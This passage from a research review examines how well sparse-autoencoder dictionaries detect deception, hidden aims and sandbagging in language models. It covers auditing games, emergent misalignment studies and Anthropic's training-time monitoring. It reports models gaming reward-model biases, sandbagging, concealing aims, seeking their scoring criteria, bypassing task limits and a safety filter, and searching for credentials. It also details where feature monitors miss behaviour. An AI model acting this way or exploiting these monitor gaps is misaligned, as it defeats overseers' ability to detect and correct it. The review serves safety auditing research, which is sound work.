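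Starting from labelled cases avoids a problem with checking a feature's label on random text, which may contain nothing that activates the feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A sample of 100 random 30-token passages has a 74% chance of containing neither, in which case it can't show whether any label for the feature is right.

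The auditor gives each transcript a single score, such as the feature's highest value on any token of the model's answer, and then sets a separate threshold in each dictionary so that the same share of honest transcripts, say 1%, is flagged. Without separate thresholds, a change in L0 could be mistaken for a change in how well the feature detects, since recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests.

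Suppose the best feature at an L0 of 30 fires on 55% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, while the best feature at an L0 of 150 fires on 80% and 9%. Raising the second feature's threshold until it fires on only 1% of honest transcripts might cut its recall to 62%. The higher L0 would then improve recall by 7 points at the same false positive rate, compared with 25 points before the adjustment.

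The false-alarm rate is an estimate. If a threshold is set using 1,000 honest transcripts and 10 of them trigger an alarm, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Working out what happened to the concept

In each dictionary, the auditor finds the best single feature and fits a classifier on a small group of features (16, for example). For comparison, the auditor also trains two linear probes, one on the model's activations and one on the dictionary's reconstructions of them. All four methods use the same training cases. The table shows invented recall figures at a 1% false-alarm rate and the most likely explanation for each pattern.

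| What happened | Best feature | Best 16 features | Probe on reconstruction | Probe on activations | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature survived | 85% | 88% | 90% | 92% | similar recall on every type |
| Split | 30% | 86% | 90% | 92% | different features catch different types |
| Absorbed | 60% | 87% | 90% | 92% | the misses are mostly of one type, on which a more specific feature fires |
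| Merged | 35% | 40% | 45% | 92% | false alarms come from a related concept |
| Scattered | 25% | 50% | 90% | 92% | many features each contribute a little |
| Lost | 10% | 15% | 20% | 92% | the reconstruction error contains the concept |
| No linear signal found | 5% | 8% | 8% | 10% | another layer or better labels may help |

Real results will be less tidy, since a concept can be partly split and partly absorbed. In a TopK dictionary, a low single-feature score has two possible causes. The encoder may give deceptive transcripts low values for that feature, or high values that the sparsity limit then sets to zero. The values before that step show which happened, and only the second cause suggests that a larger *k* would help.

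Small differences between dictionaries may be noise. Chanin calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single scores from the standard deviation *s* of five repeated runs:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.9\,s.$$

An auditor can do the same by splitting the labelled cases in five different ways. If recall varies across these splits with a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of less than about 8 points between two dictionaries is too small to interpret.

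### Public dictionaries for the comparison

Several public collections have dictionaries for the same layer with different settings.

| Model and layer | Collection | Widths | L0 or *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma Scope | five, from 65,000 to a million | about 20 to 200 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma Scope | 16,000 | 11, 36, 68, 138 and 310 |
| Gemma 3 models | Gemma Scope 2 | 16,000 and 262,000 | about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 |
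| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 19 | a public TopK set | 131,000 | 32, 64, 128 and 256 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M | SAEBench | 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | 20 to 1,000 |

The Llama set, which Saiyed and colleagues used in their work on attacks, is the simplest way to test the effect of sparsity, because its four dictionaries share a layer and a width. It also suits tests of deception or refusal better than the Gemma 2 dictionaries, because it was made for a model trained to follow instructions, while they were made for base models. To separate the effects of width and L0, an auditor needs at least two widths at similar L0s and two L0s at the same width, and Gemma Scope offers both.

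### How sensitivity changes across a collection

Tian and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for features in general. Their sensitivity test counts how often a feature fires on new texts that resemble its own examples. They ran it on 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, sampling about 2,500 features from each. A language model wrote the new texts from the examples alone, without a description of the feature, because descriptions were often too general and made the texts less likely to activate it.

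Sensitivity fell with width and rose slightly with L0. As width increased from 65,000 to a million features, the share of similar texts that a typical feature missed rose from about 7% to 14%. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues reweighted the features to give every dictionary the same mix of frequencies. They did this because wider dictionaries contain more rare features, which alone might have lowered their scores.

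Width had the same effect in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. These included nested dictionaries, even though reducing absorption is one of their main purposes. So features can become less reliable in wide dictionaries for reasons that nesting doesn't fix.

The averages are a poor guide to any one safety feature. The test's filters removed 51% of features at the smallest width and more at each larger one, so the comparison covers a shrinking and probably simpler part of each dictionary. Within one dictionary, a feature's sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often it fired (−0.06) and only weakly correlated with how well a label described it (0.24). An auditor can't identify the unreliable features from these statistics, so each candidate has to be tested.

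### Differences that come from the random seed

Two dictionaries with the same width, L0 and training text can still differ because each starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this effect by changing only the seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the total similarity between partners, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

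By this measure, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In a comparison of nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of one dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Some features without a match had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words. A clear label therefore doesn't mean a feature would appear again if someone retrained the dictionary.

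The overlap fell as width or *k* increased and rose with longer training. If an auditor finds a deception feature in a dictionary of 16,000 features but not in one of 131,000, the extra width may have split the feature, or the second dictionary may have learned different features because it started from different weights. Training another dictionary at each width with a new seed would help to distinguish these explanations.

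Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often individual features return. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a *k* of 64. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

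The average was about 75%. This figure can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and widths differ and the matching did not use encoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly every dictionary or almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared designs and L0s at the same width.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Returned in at least 95% of dictionaries | Returned in at most 5% |
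|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

Tian and colleagues found that a higher L0 makes features fire more reliably, but in the TopK dictionaries here it also makes them less likely to return after retraining. JumpReLU dictionaries changed much less with L0, which is another reason to prefer them at high L0s.

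Together, the directions of the features that seldom returned covered much the same part of the activation space in every dictionary, so these features were not simply noise. To explain this, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features for the other 80 concepts returned almost every time, but features for the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe a plane containing so many concepts about equally well, and the starting weights determine which set training finds.

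If deception is represented in such a region, each dictionary may divide it into different features, but a classifier that uses a group of features might still work in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason to record the group's recall as well as the best single feature's.

It is hard to guess whether a safety feature would be stable. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface patterns, which is encouraging. But they also fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and many safety concepts are rare. One of the paper's remedies is to build a new dictionary from the features that return most often across several training runs. This could be risky for an auditor because it could discard a rare but important feature.

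Gemma Scope can't be used to measure the effect of the seed, because every dictionary in the collection used the same one, as its developers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width may therefore resemble each other partly because they started from the same weights. Finding the same feature at L0s of 36 and 68 is weaker evidence that it survives a change in sparsity than it would be if the two dictionaries had used different seeds.

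### Differences that come from the amount of training data

Dictionaries can also differ because they were trained on different amounts of data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. For one BatchTopK design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction and single-feature classification were close to the reference even with the smaller amounts of data. Two dictionaries can therefore get similar benchmark scores with mostly different features.

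Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a random fraction of a growing dataset eventually gives the same features as training on all of it, but only under certain conditions, including that all optimal dictionaries contain the same features. This condition probably fails for the crowded plane, so more data might not make all the features agree. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

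Studies also score agreement differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures for the same pair of dictionaries: the average similarity to the nearest feature, the share of features with a near match, and the stricter share that Paulo and Belrose used. An auditor who claims that a feature "appears in both dictionaries" should state which measure they used.

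### How well a random dictionary does

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how well dictionaries do when part of them stays random, which helps to show how much of a good score could come from chance matches. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 features, versions with a random decoder or encoder kept fixed during training, and a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. Guessing would give a classification accuracy of 50%.

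| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature | Accuracy with five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Decoder kept close to random | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate the similarity when they say that these baselines "match" the trained dictionaries. Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature classification and in 20 of 30 on editing facts in the model.

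For an auditor, the most useful comparison is with the random encoder, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. A dictionary with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good classification score is less surprising. The random encoder scores 8 points below the trained dictionary when one feature is used and 12 points below when five are used. Training helps, but the best of many randomly directed features still classifies almost two thirds of cases correctly. An auditor should run the same search on a dictionary with a random encoder and report its recall next to the trained dictionary's.

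The paper's other experiment used synthetic data with 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. Each dictionary had the correct number of features and the correct L0. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly recovered the most common concepts, which agrees with the frequency rule and suggests that rare kinds of misconduct would be harder to find.

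These percentages may depend heavily on how the researchers trained the dictionaries. When Korznikov and colleagues tried the same designs on SynthSAEBench, nested dictionaries were among the worst at recovering the true directions, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created that benchmark, found them the best. The 7% to 9% figure is therefore evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct its input well while recovering very few of the true directions, but it is not an estimate of how many concepts a typical dictionary finds in a real model.

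Training both the baseline and extra seeds is practical for a small model. Each of these dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so three seeds at each of two L0s would take about three days.

### Ten incidents and no alarm

Suppose an auditor finds a feature that detects 120 of 200 labelled deceptions, a recall of 60%. The invented numbers in this table show two ways the feature could miss the other 80.

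| Type of deception | Labelled cases | Caught if misses are random | Caught if one type is absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming unfinished work is finished | 70 | 42 | 70 |
| Hiding an error | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Falsifying financial records | 80 | 48 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 120 |

Now suppose the model being audited has deceived its users ten times. If misses are random and independent, the chance that the feature stays silent on all ten is

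$$0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001,$$

or about 1 in 9,500. But a model with a bad habit may do the same thing each time. If all ten incidents are of one type, and that type is as likely to be financial as a labelled case is, the feature in the last column has a 40% chance of missing them all. If the habit is in fact falsifying financial records, it will certainly miss them.

The similarity between the incidents matters as much as the absorption. If the incidents' types were random and independent, the feature in the last column would also have only a 1 in 9,500 chance of missing all ten.

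The difference greatly affects what the auditor should believe. Suppose the auditor initially saw a 10% chance that the model had deceived users ten times and a 90% chance that it had never deceived them. Ignoring false alarms, silence lowers the probability of deception to about 1 in 86,000 if misses are random, but only to about 4% if one type of deception is absorbed and the model repeats a single type.

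If the feature never fires and its misses are random, the auditor can also put an upper limit on the number of incidents. The chance of missing all four of four incidents is 2.6%, so the auditor can rule out four or more with 95% confidence. But if another feature has absorbed the financial deceptions, there could have been any number of them without this feature firing.

Measuring recall separately for each type would reveal the problem in this example. Each type needs a fair number of cases, since true recall could be as low as 83% even if the test catches 20 out of 20. This also can't reveal a type that nobody thought to include.

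A second dictionary helps if it misses different cases from the first. Two features that each catch 60% of cases would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if both missed the same financial cases. Combining them also adds false alarms, so the auditor should measure the pair on the labelled cases instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

### What an auditor may write

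At a 1% false-alarm rate, a search of 50,000 honest transcripts will produce about 500 alarms, so "finding nothing" usually means that reviewers read the flagged transcripts and found no deception. For the feature with the absorbed type, a fair report might read:

The team searched 50,000 transcripts with one feature, at a threshold that flags about 1% of honest transcripts. The feature flagged 480 transcripts, and reviewers found no deception in them. On 200 labelled deceptions not used to choose the feature or threshold, it caught all 120 cases of unfinished work or hidden errors and none of the 80 cases of falsified financial records. The search is therefore evidence that the 50,000 transcripts don't contain the first two types of deception, but it provides no evidence about falsified financial records or types missing from the labelled set.

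The report should also name the model, layer, dictionary, width and L0, and give the recall of the linear probe and the random baseline. If the probe caught most of the financial cases, the auditor should run it on the 50,000 transcripts as well, and base any reassurance about financial deception on that search.

Results from the other dictionaries limit what the auditor can claim about the feature. If the feature appears at every width and L0 tested, the auditor may say that it survived those changes, and should add whether the dictionaries had different seeds. If it appears in only one dictionary, the auditor may still use it with its recall measured there, but shouldn't call it "the model's deception feature".

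If a probe works but no dictionary has a good feature, the auditor may report that these dictionaries have no reliable single feature for the labelled cases. If the probe also fails, the auditor may report only that the methods found no usable signal at that layer. Neither result shows that the model does not represent deception, or that it does not deceive.

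## What dictionaries have contributed to audits of models with hidden behaviour

The recall tests in the last section start from a behaviour that the auditor can already describe, but in a real audit nobody may know what to look for. Researchers imitate that situation with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can check whether a tool helped the second team reach it.

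*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. Human teams are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench has an AI agent investigate instead, since it can start afresh each time.

### An automated investigator

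AuditBench consists of 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations, as when a model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions or gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The models rarely disclose these behaviours when asked.

The default agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the altered model and add to that model's standing instructions. The researchers compared it with 12 versions that each had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that at least one describes the hidden behaviour. Each version of the agent made 896 attempts, 16 on each of the 56 altered models.

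One of the 12 tools used a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B from the company Goodfire. It worked in four steps:

1. Run the altered model on 50 fixed prompts and record its activations at layer 50.
2. Encode the activations with the dictionary and keep the 50 strongest features at each token.
3. Have a language model discard features whose labels concern syntax or other low-level patterns.
4. Have it score how well the remaining labels at each token fit a common theme, and drop tokens that score below 0.4.

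The agent then read the remaining labels. It couldn't choose the prompts, so the labels might not reflect a behaviour that appears only in an unusual situation. The last filter could also remove a useful warning, since a single "deception" feature among unrelated ones doesn't form a theme.

The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write the openings of many different texts and had the altered model continue them without the usual chat format. The dictionary gave little benefit on any group of models.

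Other tools that read or change activations did somewhat better, at least on the easier models. On the easiest group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the five such tools, including the dictionary, averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. On the models that were hardest to get a confession from, the same five tools averaged almost 4 points below the default agent.

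The dictionary did best on a model that argues against AI regulation when asked about a specific law. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with the dictionary identified it in 8. Labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

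The dictionary probably helped here, because the agent's questions followed directly from the labels. But chance may explain part of this improvement. If the dictionary made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 1 and 8 would occur in about 0.8% of comparisons, and there were 56 models in which one could appear.

### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the quality of the evidence separately by telling a language model the true behaviour and asking whether each piece of a tool's output pointed to it. Recognising evidence of a known behaviour is much easier than the agent's task, which is to think of the behaviour without being told.

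One altered model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the known tests. The dictionary showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents that saw this feature's label asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for the cheating.

Agents also left good tools unused, and never called a basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted them. Steering the model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. Their success rate with the steering tool fell to 22.3%.

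A dictionary feature with high recall on labelled cases may still contribute nothing to an audit if its label doesn't suggest what to test next. A wider dictionary might help by including a feature for code that returns memorised test answers, which would nearly identify the behaviour. It might also hurt by filling the 50 places at each token with narrow variations on the prompt's topic. AuditBench can't settle whether greater width helps, because it varied only the threshold for the theme filter, using 12 models set aside for developing tools.

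### One hidden aim behind many habits

In an earlier project, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the 2025 game so that outside researchers could study it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to act on most of these biases. It adds film recommendations, urges users to vote and writes whole numbers with unnecessary decimal places to get a higher score.

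Using the same Goodfire dictionary, the researchers summed each feature's activation on the token that opens the model's turn, over many prompts, and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them, feature 30277, fired on many of the planted habits, including the film recommendations and the decimal places. It also fired on the documents describing the biases, which suggests that the model had connected its habits with what it had read about reward models.

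In the original Llama, however, the same feature fires mainly on technical text, such as chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. Someone who labelled it from the original model's activations would probably call it "technical content", so a search of the labels would miss it. The feature may also raise false alarms in any conversation about chemistry. The researchers could see what the passages had in common because they knew about the planted habits. Films, voting and decimal places might look unrelated to an investigator who didn't. The team didn't run an auditing game and is unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone win one.

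In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run blind audits of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden aim. An agent won if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented reward-model biases. Giving the agents a dictionary didn't reliably raise their win rate. The dictionary had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them.

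The researchers had trained this dictionary on general text. They report that Bricken, Wang and others had earlier found, in the same kind of audit, that agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on text that included the documents about the invented biases but failed with one trained without them. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that training a small model's dictionary on chats gave it a much better refusal feature.

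It is also unclear what the dictionary adds when an auditor has the incriminating documents and can simply search them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a search tool for the text from the model's first stage of training, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

The agents did better with the paper's own tool, which trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. It let them find the hidden aim without any training data. But the descriptions sometimes contain false details. Each also takes about 500 tokens to write, so running the tool on every token of a large training run isn't feasible. A dictionary needs far less computation per token and might be practical at that scale.

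### Concealing answers compared with confessions

An independent researcher's informal follow-up searched the rebuilt Llama model for features that track concealment. The released training data contained 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one answer hiding the model's aim and the other admitting it. Of the dictionary's 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing answers after correction for multiple testing.

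Two of the clearest features seem to reflect an evasive style. One fires on stock phrases that describe an AI as a helpful assistant, and the other on praise for the user's question followed by a vague reply. Honest models write such sentences too. When the researcher ran the same answers through the original Llama, which had no hidden aim, the praise feature still showed half the difference it had shown in the altered model (0.020 compared with 0.040). A third feature is more promising because it distinguished the answers in the altered model but hardly did so in the original.

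None of these features is a detector yet. The researcher averaged each answer's activations before encoding them, so the results don't show which tokens would activate a feature. The follow-up also didn't measure how many concealing answers each feature would detect in new conversations.

### Models that hide their abilities

A model *sandbags* when it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could tell models that sandbag from models that don't. In the main game, two of the five models sandbagged. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the investigators.

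The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after the rules allowed them to retrain the models. They used no dictionaries either time, because they thought training one for each model would take too long.

After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's dictionary to the two sandbagging models. Some of the strongest features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an investigator might reasonably have found suspicious. But on the same ability tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama concerned explaining why the model can't fulfil an unethical request, although its answers contained no explicit refusals. An investigator might therefore have wrongly concluded that the original Llama was sandbagging too.

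The result for another feature, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect, depends heavily on the comparison. In one of the sandbagging models, this feature rose more on the ability tests than it did in the original Llama, but from a lower starting point. These invented values show the pattern.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Ability tests | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
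| Original Llama | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Sandbagging model | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

An auditor using a fixed threshold of 2.9 would flag the original model and clear the sandbagging one. The difference appears only after adjusting for each model's ordinary level, and the investigators in the game had no access to the original model. The real feature also tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly, and it wasn't among the strongest features, which an investigator would have inspected first. Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether dictionaries would have helped.

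### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Dictionaries have done better when researchers could compare a model with an earlier version of it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been trained on wrong advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One version advised a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

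The researchers used one dictionary of 2.1 million features, with *k* set to 64, trained on the middle layer of the base model. They used 44 test prompts to measure how much each feature's average activation rose after the wrong-advice training. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation rose most and kept the ten with the strongest effects on misaligned answers.

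The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the altered models. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones.

The feature also gave an early warning, as its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were wrong and the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of wrong examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for computer code. This is the best evidence in these studies that a dictionary can reveal a problem that an ordinary behavioural test misses.

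Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit. They already knew the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and were comparing a model before and after a short, narrow round of training. When they ranked features using the training examples instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still in the top 100. An auditor could therefore have found these features without knowing the behaviour, but would have needed some idea of it to test their effects by steering.

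The toxic persona feature doesn't account for every misaligned reply. It was not very active in some models that gave such replies after the team trained them on human-written answers. Those replies were often barely coherent, and the researchers think they had a different cause.

The sarcasm features are the part of the study most relevant to dictionary width. Separate features responded to sarcastic advice, sarcastic reported speech and sarcasm in fiction, and their directions overlapped but weren't the same. This looks like splitting, so a smaller dictionary might have had one general sarcasm feature. The distinction could matter in an audit, because obviously wrong advice increased the activation of the feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice increased that of a feature for understatement. Wang and colleagues used only one dictionary, so they couldn't check whether a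 narrower one would have merged these features or lost them.

### Finding features that influence an answer

The features that change most during fine-tuning needn't be the ones that cause the new behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each feature's influence on a particular answer. Their method needs only one model, which suits an auditor who has no earlier version. For a feature with direction $d_i$, the estimate at one token is

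$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here *a* is the activation and $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation. A lower loss means a more likely answer. Suppose moving one unit along $d_i$ lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation lies three units further along $d_i$ than average. Then $\delta_i$ is 0.6, so returning to the average would raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers averaged $\delta_i$ over the prompt, did the same for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, and took the difference.

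The method was tested on a misaligned model and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, a behaviour close to sycophancy. In both cases, the method's top 100 features included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. The same feature ranked first for both behaviours. Turning it up increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. The ordinary texts that activate it most strongly are long political arguments, with no obvious link to sycophancy.

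The formula leaves out the encoder, so an auditor who wants a detector still has to measure how often the feature fires on such answers. The dictionary had about 2 million features, and the researchers didn't repeat the ranking with a dictionary of a different size or sparsity.

### Monitoring a model during training

A developer can also use a dictionary to choose which transcripts people should read. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how Anthropic did this. Researchers listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring), and found features for each by comparing pairs of texts. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's highest value was in the top 1% for a comparison set.

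Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups. The filtering directly addresses features that respond to deception as a subject, but it relies on another language model to distinguish text about deception from actual deception.

The monitoring revealed several real incidents in early versions of the model. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as the model got around the limits of a web-browsing task to run commands directly.

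In a separate investigation of overly aggressive actions, a safety filter had stopped Claude from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. Claude left the setting out but wrote a comment telling the user to add it later. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game of secret roles, by contrast, four features labelled for deception were mostly inactive while models lied. The Claude example is better evidence that a feature can respond to a model's behaviour, not only to a text's topic. But Anthropic chose it as an illustration, and the card's account of the monitoring gives no recall for any feature.

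The features also don't show that the model thought it was doing something wrong. A second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check.

Steering these features had unexpected effects. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while an "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. Turning the feature either down or up reduced this behaviour. With the feature turned down, the model carried on with the task by ordinary means, and with it turned up, the model identified the danger and refused. An auditor who expected turning the feature up to increase the behaviour would have wrongly dismissed the feature. The effects of individual features also often changed as training continued, so auditors should repeat such tests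 when the model changes, even if they keep the same dictionary.

Monitoring more features also produces more false alarms. If an auditor watches 50 features, and each independently flags 1% of harmless transcripts, at least one feature will flag about 40% of harmless transcripts. The sorting step is therefore essential, but no person will see a real incident that it removes by mistake.

Anthropic's account doesn't compare dictionaries of different widths or L0s. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, lists a feature numbered 96,697, so the dictionary probably has at least that many features. If a dictionary with another width or L0 had split the "strategic manipulation" feature, a reviewer might not have seen the search for scoring criteria.

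### The dictionaries behind these audits

None of these audits compared widths or L0s, and few of them tested whether a dictionary helps someone who doesn't know the answer.

| Audit | Dictionary | Did the searcher know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench | Goodfire, about 65,000 features | no |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, rebuilt model | the same | yes |
| Follow-up on concealment | the same | yes |
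| Taylor and colleagues, after the game | the same | yes |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 | trained on general text | no |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2.1 million features, *k* = 64 | yes |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | about 2 million features | yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | probably at least 97,000 features | concepts chosen in advance |

In both blind tests, the dictionary added little or nothing overall. The successes came from people who already knew the behaviour or had a list of concepts to monitor. Four of the eight rows also rely on the same public dictionary, which DeLeeuw and colleagues probably used in their steering experiments. A gap in that dictionary could have weakened all four results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

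AuditBench would be a good place to test the settings directly. Researchers could train dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B at two widths and two L0s, using the same text, and give each to the same agent. With 896 runs per dictionary, the agent's success rates with two equally useful dictionaries would rarely differ by more than about 4.5 percentage points. Researchers could first check whether each dictionary's labels contain strong evidence of the planted behaviour, which would take fewer resources than running the agent. If a new width improved the evidence but not the agent's success, they would know to work on how the agent uses the labels before training another dictionary.
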